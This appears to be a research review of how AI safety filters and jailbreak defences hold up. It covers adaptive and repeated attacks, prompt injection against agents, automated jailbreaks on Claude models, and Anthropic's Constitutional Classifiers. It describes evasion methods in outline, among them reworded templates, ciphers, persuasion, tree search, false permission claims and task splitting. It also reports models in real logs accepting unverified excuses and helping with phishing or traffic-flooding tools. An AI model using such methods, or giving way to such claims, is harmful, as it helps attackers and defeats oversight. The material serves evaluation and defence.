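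Unfamiliar sources cause false alarms too. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested seven injection detectors, keeping all prompts derived from the same original together in either the training set or the test set. One detector had an F1 above 0.98 on the ordinary test but blocked about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security-related subjects, drawn from public sources. Adding tricky harmless examples to the training data almost eliminated false alarms on similar prompts, but the rate stayed high on the prompts from public sources. Another detector kept near-perfect recall in most domains but caught only 43.5% of attacks in text about code.

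### Separating memory from difficulty

To separate the effect of memorisation from the effect of harder prompts, a tester needs prompts that mean the same thing and differ in only one respect. Suppose a filter catches 90% of 200 harmful requests from a public benchmark. The tester writes a new version of each, just as blunt, and recall falls to 70%. This 20-point drop measures how much the filter relied on familiar wording. The tester then rewrites the new versions as business tasks that ask for the same harmful help, and recall falls to 35%. The disguise accounts for this further 35-point drop. A tester who skipped the blunt rewrites would see only the fall from 90% to 35%, and might attribute all of it to memorisation.

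The comparison works only if the rewrite keeps the original meaning. If it asks for something milder, a filter may be right to pass it. *Intent Laundering* (2026) has a useful check, although it tests models, not filters. It rewrites prompts from safety datasets to remove their alarming connotations and change their setting. A judge then decides whether the model's answer serves the original malicious purpose and whether the details would work in practice. This catches rewrites that have become too vague to get the attacker anything.

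Bassani and Sanchez suspected that some filters had been trained on DeepInception, the nested-fiction attack, so they reworded its template and kept its logic. Granite Guardian 3 2B missed none of the dangerous requests in the original template but up to 98 of 100 in the reworded one. It also flagged every harmless request in the original, which is strong evidence that it had learned to recognise the template. The evidence is weaker for ShieldGemma 9B. Its misses rose from 33 to 80, but it flagged none of the harmless requests in the original, so the new template may just have made dangerous requests harder to detect.

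*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) expresses 647 requests at three levels of bluntness while keeping the intent fixed. Llama Guard 3 flagged 15% of the mildest versions and 94% of the bluntest, while Qwen3Guard flagged 40% and 99%. Indirect wording alone can therefore produce a drop as large as the one Young found, without any memorisation. Qwen3Guard's 40% is also close to its score on Young's new prompts. This makes difficulty a likelier explanation than memorisation for most of the drop Young found, but nobody has tested this by running blunt and disguised rewrites of Young's public prompts through the same filters.

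Lowering the threshold recovers only some of the loss. The study tested one filter on 105 requests that the guarded model had answered. At a false positive rate of 1% on real conversations, the filter caught 24% of them, and at 10% it caught 68%. A retrained version caught 89% at the 1% setting, so the mild wording contained enough information to identify most of these requests. But the retrained version also flagged 9.4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, compared with 0.4% for the original.

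Rewording instructions in English had almost no effect on agent guards in a carefully controlled 2026 test. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 of these guards, which are filters that check each action an AI agent is about to take. They reworded the user's instructions in six ways, had two models from different companies check the meaning, and left the agent's actions and everything else unchanged. For comparison, they included a placebo that altered only the spacing. Beyond the placebo's effect, English rewording changed at most 1.4% of any general-purpose guard's verdicts and 3.5% of the worst specialised guard's. Translation had a larger effect, up to 10.5% for one guard when the instructions were in Swahili.

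This is weak evidence about disguised attacks, because the researchers reworded the honest user's request and left the attack unchanged. A guard can judge the action without relying much on the request. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate guard in the test, gave the same verdicts with the request removed as it did with the original wording. The placebo, which changed only the spacing, is worth copying. It changed 12.7% of the verdicts from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b guard, and without it the researchers would have attributed those changes to the rewording.

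## What filters miss when the attacker adapts to each refusal

Most of the tests described so far sent each prompt once. An attacker who gets a refusal can try again, and small chances add up. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, and no attempt affects the others, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 63% chance in 100. So a system that stops 99% of attempts will probably fail at least once against someone who makes 100.

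Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, use the same formula but warn that it may not hold when some requests are harder than others or when the attacker adapts. Repeated attempts help the attacker less than the formula predicts when difficulty varies, and usually more when the attacker adapts.

### Why attempts are not independent

Suppose the average chance of success is still 1%, but half the requests have a 2% chance and the other half have none. With a hundred attempts at each request, at least one attempt will succeed for about 87% of the first half and none of the second, or 43% overall. In the extreme case, one request in a hundred works every time and the rest never work, so repeated attempts don't increase the number of requests that succeed. The average success rate for single attempts isn't enough to tell which case applies.

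*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much requests vary in difficulty by making 100 attempts at each. In its model, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to N^−α. The exponent α comes from the data, and it is small when many requests have almost no chance of working. If α is 0.3 and 60% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts, about 30% would still be unbroken after 1,000, because 10^−0.3 is about a half.

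The best predictions for 1,000 attempts were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12.0 for a simpler method. The ranking of attacks can also change as attempts increase. Of two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, one did worse on the first attempt but had overtaken the other by the fifteenth. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) assumes a different spread of difficulty and disputes that success follows a clean power law, so it is risky to extrapolate far beyond the number of attempts a tester has made.

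Repeating a request word for word can also get past a model's refusals. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an old open model from Meta. When they sent each request once, a language model acting as judge found no harmful answers. When they sent each one 100 times, unchanged, the judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. Chat models choose their words partly at random, so a request that fails once may succeed later. A trained classifier normally gives the same text the same score every time, so an attacker has to change a blocked request to get it past an input filter.

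The judge's mistakes add up too. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as harmful, 100 harmless answers will produce at least one false success 63% of the time. The crudest judge that Nguyen and colleagues used, which only checked for typical refusal phrases, counted the attack as successful on all 50 requests.

### What the attacker learns from each reply

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026) measures how much an attacker gains from reading the target's replies. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios in which an AI agent does a task, such as assessing a vendor or drafting support replies, while an attacker controls some of the text it reads. The attacker is also a language model and has up to 15 rounds. After each round, it sees the agent's reply and the scorer's feedback, but the agent has no memory of earlier rounds. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each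 played both attacker and agent, in 945 battles altogether. The agents had no separate filter, so the benchmark tests only the models.

Attackers won 0% of battles against Opus, 0% against GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini in the first round. After 15 rounds, they had won 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, respectively. (Jain and colleagues reported slightly higher figures in their conference abstract, 8.3% to 19.0%.) Across all battles, the success rate was 0.3% after one round, 3.7% after three, 9.0% after ten and 11.4% after 15, and it was still rising when the battles stopped.

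To check whether more tries alone could explain this rise, Jain and colleagues ran three of the scenarios with an attacker that had the same 15 tries but couldn't see its earlier attempts or the replies. It won none of 36 battles, whereas the attacker with a memory won 13. Two of the 13 are doubtful because the agent had approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but chance can't explain even 11 wins against none. In these scenarios, nearly all the benefit of persistence came from feedback.

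The near-zero result for the first round is less striking than it looks, because the designers revised their scenarios partly so that successful attacks would emerge over several rounds. Those revisions would have removed scenarios in which the first attempt succeeded.

Jain and colleagues also saved the attacks from 62 successful battles and replayed them unchanged. The attacks worked in 67% of trials against the model they had originally succeeded against, but in only 12% against the other two models. An attacker can therefore practise on a private account and then use the finished attack on someone else's agent, if it runs the same model. Because attacks often fail against other models, a fixed test set developed against one model will make another look much safer than it is.

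In one comparison, giving the defending agent memory of earlier rounds cut the attacker's success rate from 57% to 31%. Filters that read one exchange at a time have no such memory, so they process the tenth rewording of a refused request as if it were the first request.

### Twelve published defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* is the best-known study of adaptive attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, a group that includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, released it in October 2025 and published it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They attacked 12 published defences. The developers of most of these had reported attack success rates near zero in their own tests, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

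The attacks come from four families, all of which propose an attack, score how close it came, keep the most promising versions and revise them:

- Gradient methods use the model's internal numbers to work out which changes to the text would help, so they need full access to the model.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model to earn higher scores.
- Search methods keep a pool of attacks and have a language model write variations on the better ones.
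- In the fourth family, people do the work. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

Four of the 12 defences were filters, and the researchers tested all four against prompt injection. The attacks targeted an agent doing simulated office tasks. These are system tests, because an attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the attacker's task. The table gives percentages for an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for the column of tries.

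| Filter | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the search attack | Median tries to first success | Ordinary tasks the agent completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 13 | 74 |
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 26 | 94 | 21 | 72 |
| Model Armor (Google) | 28 | 90 | 22 | 59 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 30 | 39 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 46 | 39 |

Prompt Guard and Model Armor hardly reduced the success of the fixed attack, so their weakness was clear before the attacker adapted to them. A fixed test of PIGuard would have been badly misleading, because the attack's success rate rose from 0% to 71% once the attacker could respond to the filter. PIGuard still held up best of the four, perhaps partly because it blocks so much. The agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without a filter.

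With GPT-5 Mini as the agent's model, the fixed attack never succeeded, even without a filter. Testing only that combination would have made every filter look perfect. The search attack succeeded 75% of the time without a filter and between 49% and 81% of the time with one.

Many of the successful injections read like plausible workplace rules and did not openly tell the agent to ignore its user. A filter that caught them would also flag a lot of legitimate office text. Nasr and colleagues say that stacking filters doesn't solve this, though they still think filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

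On the 29 scenarios that both the contest participants and the search program attacked, the participants together broke all of them and the program broke 69%. That comparison favours the participants, because up to several hundred people worked on each scenario while the program had a single run. The best individual who tried all 29 broke 75%.

### Budget, access and bans

One objection to these results is that the attacker had more information than a real one would. After each try, Nasr and colleagues gave the search program the filter's verdict and confidence score, while most products show only the refusal. With the score, an attacker can tell that a rewording has helped even when the filter still blocks it.

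The contest addresses part of this objection. Its participants saw no scores and did not know whether a filter was present, but they still beat every challenge. They could, however, watch the agent's reasoning and actions. An attacker who plants text on a web page can't watch the agent on a victim's computer, but may see something similar by running the same product on their own account. The weights of some filters, including Prompt Guard, are public, so an attacker can also practise against a private copy and read its scores.

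The budget is harder to dismiss. The search program had up to 800 tries per scenario, and Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they were testing whether each defence could withstand attack, not how much effort it would take to break. Their results show that the filters fail the strictest standard for keeping pace, under which a filter must miss nothing. Their evidence on the economic standard is thinner, but it isn't encouraging for the filters. Across the four filters and four models, the median number of tries to a first success was between 21 and 93. These medians leave out scenarios that the program never broke, so they understate the work involved. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, adding a filter raised the median from 13 tries to between 21 and 46, which is a real increase in work but a small one for an automated attacker.

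Three of the filters are small text classifiers, and Google does not publish the design of the fourth. The results don't carry over directly to larger systems such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which have been through long attacks of their own.

None of these tests included a provider that bans the attacker's account. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success and the provider bans an account after 20 attempts. One account then gives the attacker an 18% chance of at least one success, and getting back to 63% takes five accounts. Bans therefore limit attackers only to the extent that new accounts are hard to get. They do least against someone who practises on a private copy of the filter, because the provider sees only the finished attack.

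Providers also can't close accounts over a single block, since many blocks are false alarms. A sensible rule would depend on how similar an account's blocked requests are, since an attacker tends to send many versions of one request, while an honest customer's false alarms are more likely to be unrelated.

### Automated attacks on three Claude models

The filters that Nasr and colleagues attacked date from 2025 or earlier. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports automated jailbreaks against more recent models: Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The study used four kinds of attack and 7,826 harmful goals, ranging from harassment to malware.

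Static disguises make a fixed change to the request, such as encoding it or putting it into a role-play template. In one-shot persuasion, a language model reframes the request once, without feedback, using the kind of argument that might sway a person. In iterative refinement, the attacking model rewrites its prompt after each refusal. Tree search, the TAP method that Xin and colleagues also used, develops several versions at once and drops the weaker ones.

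When an automated scorer flagged an answer as harmful, five models from five different companies judged it again. Franco counted a success only if at least four of them agreed. Depending on the attack and the target, this panel rejected between 6% and about 85% of the flagged answers, so a study with only the first scorer could have reported much higher rates. The panel never saw answers that the scorer had missed, however, so the true rates may be somewhat higher than these percentages:

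| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static disguises | 0.17 | 0.04 | not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.0 | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| Iterative refinement | 7.7 | 4.7 | not run |
| Tree search | 8.5 | 5.0 | 8.8 |
| Tree search, counting only attempts that got a reply | 10.1 | 9.7 | 12.1 |

Static disguises almost never worked. The comparison with tree search is slightly unfair, because each of the six disguises tried on a goal counted as an attempt, while a whole tree search counted as one. But even if every success had been on a different goal, the disguises would have broken only 1.0% of the goals on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5. Bassani and Sanchez found that ciphers hid dangerous requests from most open filters. That weakness matters less when the model behind the filter won't give harmful help in response to a cipher.

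The results only partly support Franco's claim that most of the remaining successes come from attacks that adapt to refusals. In the tree searches against the two Fable models, slightly more than half of the successes came at the first of three steps, when the attacker had seen little or nothing of the target's replies. Against Fable 5.1, persuasion with no feedback did nearly as well as the full search. Much of the advantage over static disguises therefore seems to come from better wording. Feedback mattered far more in the benchmark by Jain and colleagues, but its attackers were trying to manipulate agents in scenarios that the designers had tuned to take several rounds.

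Fable 5.1 looks much worse than its predecessor, Fable 5, at resisting persuasion. On goals involving psychological manipulation, the two attacks together succeeded against it 45.6% of the time. Some of the difference may come from the attacker, because Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the others, using a newer attacking model, and did not rerun Fable 5 with it. A stronger attacker could have raised Fable 5.1's rates, but it would not easily explain why tree search succeeded less often against Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5 on child-safety goals (5.5% compared with 10.2%). Franco considers the direction of the overall change better established than its size.

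The tests also covered the models unevenly. Fable 5.1 faced only persuasion and tree search. Iterative refinement covered 38 of the 55 subcategories of harm for Opus 4.8 and 27 for Fable 5, which makes that row a poor basis for comparing the two. Opus 4.8 does worst if only one or two judges have to agree, and Fable 5.1 does worst if three or more do. Fable 5 does best regardless of the number.

Empty replies are the hardest result to interpret. They can't be harmful, so they lower the attack success rate. Across persuasion and tree search attacks, Opus 4.8 returned some text in 91% of attempts, Fable 5.1 in 76% and Fable 5 in 56%. Among attempts that got a reply, tree search broke Fable 5 about as often as Opus 4.8. Persuasion success rates still differed widely, at 3.1% for Opus 4.8, 0.7% for Fable 5 and 9.5% for Fable 5.1.

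An empty reply could mean that the model declined to answer or that one of Anthropic's filters blocked the exchange. Franco used the programming interface, where fallback is off by default. The study does not separate the two causes, and Franco notes that it did not model the filters and monitoring of a finished product. If filters caused much of the silence, Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 under tree search is largely due to them. The cybersecurity results would fit that explanation, because Anthropic filters the Fable models heavily on that subject. Tree search succeeded on 11.4% of cybersecurity goals against Opus 4.8, but on only 0.6% against Fable 5 and 1.1% against Fable 5.1. Better training of the models could also have produced this difference.

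The study also provides a little evidence about bans. Franco's campaigns made about 150,000 attempts in all, and the interruptions Franco describes came from a software bug and running out of credit, not from bans. The requests went through a gateway, a service that passes customers' requests on to the model, which may have made it harder for Anthropic to trace them to one user.

### What real attackers do

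Researchers' attacks may be more elaborate than criminals' attacks. In August 2026, Cisco's security research group, Talos, published an analysis of prompt logs from people using AI for hacking, fraud and spam. The logs came from coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers accidentally exposed the logs online and mostly used closed models.

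Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* reports that most users claimed to own the target or have permission, or described the work as a hacking contest or a bug bounty (a scheme in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws). Some split a project into harmless-looking pieces across several sessions. One saved a claim of permission in the tool's long-term memory, so it applied to every later session. The paper reports no sophisticated encoding or trickery.

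In one case, a model objected that a planned mass mailing was close to phishing because the recipients had never signed up. The user then claimed that the addresses belonged to former members of his own site. The model accepted this without evidence, dropped its objection and offered an innocent explanation for file names that suggested otherwise. Another user, who seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions, wanted software to flood websites with traffic. The model objected repeatedly, but only after it had built the basic tool.

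Some refusals held. A model declined to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation and refused to build a form for stealing passwords. In other sessions, the same user got help with password attacks after briefly claiming to own the site.

Cisco Talos concludes that the safeguards gave little protection. But the logs aren't enough to calculate an attack success rate, because nobody knows how many similar users gave up or lost their accounts, and people who leave their logs exposed may not be typical criminals. The analysis doesn't distinguish between a model's own refusals and blocks by a filter. Many of the requests, such as those to look for flaws in a website, are ones that companies deliberately allow because security professionals make them every day.

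The behaviour in these logs is closer to Franco's one-shot persuasion than to a search with 800 tries. For attackers like these, how often a plausible excuse works on a system probably matters more than how well the system resists long optimisation. None of the three attack studies measured the other common method, splitting a task across sessions, although Anthropic's testers at Trajectory Labs had some success with it against Fable 5.1.

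When a model refused to look for weaknesses in apps on the messaging service Telegram, one user in the logs switched to an uncensored model, which did the work. The resulting agent copied one app's database, with records of more than 1,300 users. No test of a single product can measure this kind of adaptation, and better filters on the first model would not have prevented it. Those filters can only deny an attacker the first model's capabilities that the uncensored model lacks.

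## Classifiers built to guard a few dangerous subjects

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented strong filters on any commercial model. They are larger than most of the filters that Nasr and colleagues broke, and they guard only a few subjects, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Anthropic built these classifiers to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that unlock a wide range of forbidden help. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, so they need detailed and reliable help with nearly every step.

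### A written policy turned into training data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the first version of these classifiers, which Anthropic has since replaced, in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They began with a "constitution", a plain-English list of what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked topics included acquiring, producing and dispersing restricted chemicals. The allowed topics included school chemistry, household products and gardening. The allowed topics also included unrelated crimes, such as counterfeiting money and writing ransomware, because this filter was meant to catch only chemical weapons.

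The constitution then served as a recipe for training examples:

1. A language model without the usual training to refuse wrote requests on every topic in the lists, followed by harmful and harmless answers.
2. Automated tools translated and paraphrased these examples and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several changes.
3. A language model read descriptions of known attack techniques and invented new attacks, including some that ran over many turns.
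4. The researchers added ordinary harmless requests, written by contractors, to keep false alarms down.

A reworded example keeps the label of the original, so the classifier can't separate harmful from harmless by wording alone. It can't rely on topic alone either, because the allowed list also gives it many examples of harmless chemistry. To cover a new subject, the team edits the list and generates new data.

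Sharma and colleagues trained two filters on the result. The input filter checked the request and also learned to block attempts to agree on a code with the model, because the output filter might not detect harm in a coded answer. The output filter estimated, after each new token, whether the finished answer would be harmful. In about 1.2% of cases in a test on 10,000 attacks, it stopped the answer only after harmful details had appeared.

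### Two systems with different results

The best-known results from 2025 come from two different systems. The first was a prototype covering all four kinds of weapon. Anthropic invited 405 people to red-team it (attack it with the company's consent), and 183 actively participated. They tried to get it to answer ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on it, but claim only "over 3,000" because the 90% confidence interval runs from 3,242 to 7,417.

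None of the 113 reports submitted answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. Nine reports answered more than six questions to that standard. At the unguarded model's full level of detail, the best report answered five questions, and the best participant answered six across all their reports. Some of the highest scores came from very long answers that earned points from the automated grader without being especially useful.

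One report did seem to answer everything, but a software error had let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues don't count this against the classifier, which is fair in a test of the filter, but in a test of the whole system it would be a successful attack.

The prototype was also unusable, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat site.

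The second system guarded only against chemical weapons. It used smaller classifiers, more harmless examples and recalibrated thresholds. On 5,000 real conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic tested it with 10,000 generated attacks, which succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and 4.4% of the time with the filters on. When the paper came out, this more practical system had results only from automated tests, while the first system had withstood thousands of hours of human attack but was too strict to sell.

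In a smaller experiment, Sharma and colleagues measured the contributions of the model and the filters separately by sending a sample of the participants' prompts to several versions of the prototype. A model with no safety training gave a sufficiently harmful answer to only about 16% of them, probably because participants had changed the questions so much in disguising them. Ordinary safety training reduced this only slightly, to 14%, while adding the input filter reduced it to 2% and adding both filters reduced it to 0.5%.

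### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week attacking a version of its classifiers built to block chemical-weapons information. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions. The 339 people who got past at least the first question spent a total of about 3,700 hours on the challenge.

The system withstood attacks for five days. In the final two days, four participants got it to answer all eight questions. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. The other two participants used methods that didn't meet its definition of universal. The successful attacks used familiar techniques, including encodings, role-play, substituted vocabulary and prompt injection.

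According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. Adapting their techniques to new questions also took time, and participants who had already answered seven questions needed at least three more hours for the eighth.

The rules made the challenge easier than a real attack in some ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, though in normal service it could have investigated suspicious accounts and retrained the classifiers. A real attacker, however, can take more than a week. The classifiers Anthropic deployed that May were smaller than those in the challenge and targeted a lower false-positive rate, so the company warned that they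 might be less robust.

### Judging the answer together with the conversation

Further testing exposed a weakness in using separate filters for requests and answers. Some attacks scattered a harmful request through harmless material for the model to reassemble. Others disguised the answer so that it made sense only alongside the request. The redesigned system, Constitutional Classifiers++, appeared in January 2026. Cunningham and colleagues built it in three steps and had people attack it at each one.

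They first replaced the two filters with an exchange classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. In the old system, red-teamers had found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer all eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. These took 27 hours on average to find. In the new system, red-teamers found one such jailbreak, which took 100 hours. But the exchange classifier needed 50% more computing than the two filters, because a larger model now had to read every answer.

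The second step was a cascade, in which a classifier about a third the size of the main one screened traffic first and passed roughly 10% of it to the main one. The first classifier never refuses an exchange, so frequent false alarms are acceptable. Together with newer models and better engineering, the cascade cut computing to less than a fifth of what the exchange classifier needed. OpenAI's biology safeguards also use two stages, but the first only checks whether the subject is biology, while Anthropic's checks for signs of a jailbreak.

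Finally, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the small first classifier with a probe on the guarded model's activations. Training a probe to judge an unfinished answer is awkward because the label describes the whole exchange. If two answers open with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to something dangerous, ordinary training labels that paragraph harmful in one case and harmless in the other, so the probe learns to score it at about 0.5.

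To avoid this, they weighted each position in the text by how harmful the probe already thought it was:

w_t = e^(z_t/τ) / Σ_s e^(z_s/τ)

Here z_t is the probe's raw score at token t, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and τ is a constant, set to 1. The sum runs over every position in the exchange. If the harmless opening scores −4 and the dangerous part scores 3, a token in the dangerous part counts about 1,100 times as much in training as one in the opening. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In an exchange that stays harmless throughout, the same weighting heavily penalizes any spike in the score. This is useful because one spike is enough to interrupt an honest user.

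When the probe's score is high enough, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier and combines the two raw scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, this kind of combination let fewer attacks through than either part alone. It also did better than two ordinary classifiers combined, because the probe and a classifier differed more in their verdicts than the two classifiers did. Used alone, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the classifiers did.

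The table compares the four systems. A jailbreak counts as high-risk if it gets a system to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing (old design = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Red-teaming attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
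| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction in compute relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. Relative to the old design, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final system's compute at roughly 1% of the model's.

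The size of the improvement in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38 percentage points in the 2025 paper. But Anthropic's later version of the old design had a refusal rate of 0.073%, and the drop from that is only about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two systems before it. The 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the system ran in the background. It includes any harmful requests the system correctly flagged, so the false positive rate could be a little lower.

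The evidence that the final system is more robust is weaker than the evidence that it uses less compute. If it were as breakable per attempt as the exchange classifier, red-teamers would have found an average of about 1.8 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or none about 48% of the time. Even at the old design's rate, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The final system may well be the most robust of the four, but the red teaming mainly showed that Anthropic greatly reduced its compute use without making it obviously weaker.

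### What "no attack answered all eight questions" means

Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, and none of their attacks got it to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. This is good evidence that universal jailbreaks weren't easy for those red-teamers to find. If finding one took an average of 580 hours of their combined effort, they would have had only a 5% chance of finding none.

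Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours of later testing is poor evidence that such jailbreaks have become harder to find. The public challenge in 2025 produced one clearly universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, a 1,736-hour test would have a 63% chance of finding none. The two tests used different questions and rules, so the comparison is rough, but the later one was too short to show an improvement even if there was one.

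The result also leaves out partial successes. The one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find, must have gotten answers to six or seven of the eight questions. An attack that got five wouldn't have counted as high-risk, though five detailed answers about a weapon could matter a good deal. The test also measures whether one technique works on all the questions, while a real attacker could use a different one for each.

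Results also depend on who attacks the classifiers. No participant in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got past the two-stage cascade and drew out answers to every question as detailed as an unguarded model's. But Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK AI Security Institute, reported that an automated attack had succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers and GPT-5's input filter. The attack set off so many flags before it succeeded that an ordinary account would probably have been banned.

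Anthropic's automated attacks now do better than the people who enter its bounties. In an October 2026 update, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* compares an automated red-teaming system with the best human entries from bounties that ran from April to September, on eight questions and three generations of the company's biological-weapons classifiers. The automated system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months. The update gives no scores, so the winning answers may still have been incomplete. A filter that has survived a thousand hours of human effort may not survive two days of an automated attack, and hours of human testing will become a less useful measure of a filter's strength as automated attackers become more common.

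Red teaming also tests a filter only where it is running. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap in which the biological-weapons classifiers did not screen contractors' exchanges with Anthropic's models. No amount of red teaming the classifiers would have revealed the gap.

### Why a narrow subject is easier to guard

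A filter for a rare subject can be strict without annoying many people. For example, if harmless questions close to a guarded subject make up 0.5% of a service's traffic, and the filter wrongly blocks one in ten of them, it wrongly blocks 0.05% of all traffic. If the company guards so many subjects that such questions make up 20% of traffic, the same error rate blocks 2% of all traffic. A narrow filter's mistakes mostly affect specialists. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on traffic as a whole.

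Weapons are also easier to define than harm in general. A constitution can list the restricted chemicals and the steps for making weapons from them, and very few honest users need those details. Anthropic can vet the ones who do and exempt them from the filters. Much other misuse depends on who is asking, as with the vendor-database request in Young's tests, and a filter can't determine that from the text alone, however much training data it has.

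Then there is the number of steps. Sharma and colleagues give an illustrative calculation in which an attacker completes each step of a project with a probability of 95% given full help and 50% given half the detail. Going by their best red-teamer, they assume that someone facing the filters gets full help on 60% of steps and half the detail on the rest. The average chance per step is then

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

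and the filters multiply the chance of completing all N steps by (0.77/0.95)^N. For a 50-step project, this cuts the chance of success by a factor of about 36,000, which Sharma and colleagues give as roughly five orders of magnitude. For ten steps the factor is about 8, and for a single step the chance falls by only 19%. The same leaky filter could be a serious obstacle to a weapons programme and nearly useless against someone who wants one phishing email.

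The 50-step figure is too optimistic because it assumes a single independent try at each step, while a real attacker who fails can ask again. But the best red-teamer was probably more skilled than most attackers, and the grader gave that person more help than a real attacker would get.

Even a very narrow subject isn't easy to guard. Before the first Constitutional Classifiers, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, tried to stop models from helping people make a bomb. They tested ordinary safety training, extra training on known attacks and several classifiers, and each defence failed against at least one kind of attack. Their own classifier, which read the request and answer together, did best. People made over 3,000 attempts against it and found six that worked, which the researchers used to improve it. The improved classifier missed only one of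 321 known jailbreaks, but that one worked consistently.

They also had people judge the answers, because if an automated grader decided which ones were harmful, a company could use the same grader as its filter and get a perfect score, whatever mistakes the grader made. This concern applies to many filter tests.

Narrow filters also leave a lot unguarded, partly by design. Before deploying its classifiers in May 2025, Anthropic ran them on two public tests of knowledge related to weapons and dangerous biology. The classifiers blocked 64.6% of the questions or answers in one test and 72.3% in the other, compared with 100% in Anthropic's own trial of planning a biological attack. The company hadn't expected to block everything in the public tests, because their makers had left out the most dangerous questions. But it acknowledged that its protection was weaker against attackers who need only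 a little help and against routes to a weapon that it hadn't planned for.

A company can widen a classifier's scope to cover some of those routes, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's original biology filter, but doing so loses much of the advantage of a narrow classifier.

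## Retraining filters after new attacks, and whether break-in times are rising

When an attack gets past a filter, the filter's makers can turn it into training data, as Wang, Hughes and colleagues did with the six attempts that beat their bomb classifier. How much this helps depends on how long the repair takes and whether the retrained filter also stops the next version of the attack.

### From a report to a repaired filter

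The company first has to learn that the attack exists. The filter can't help with this, because it let the request through. Companies learn of attacks from bounty hunters, hired testers, government testers and slower checks on finished conversations. Beaumont (2025), director of the UK AI Security Institute, writes in *Our 2025 year in review* that the institute's biosecurity red teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities. Criminals don't report the attacks they find, so a technique that one group keeps secret may work for months.

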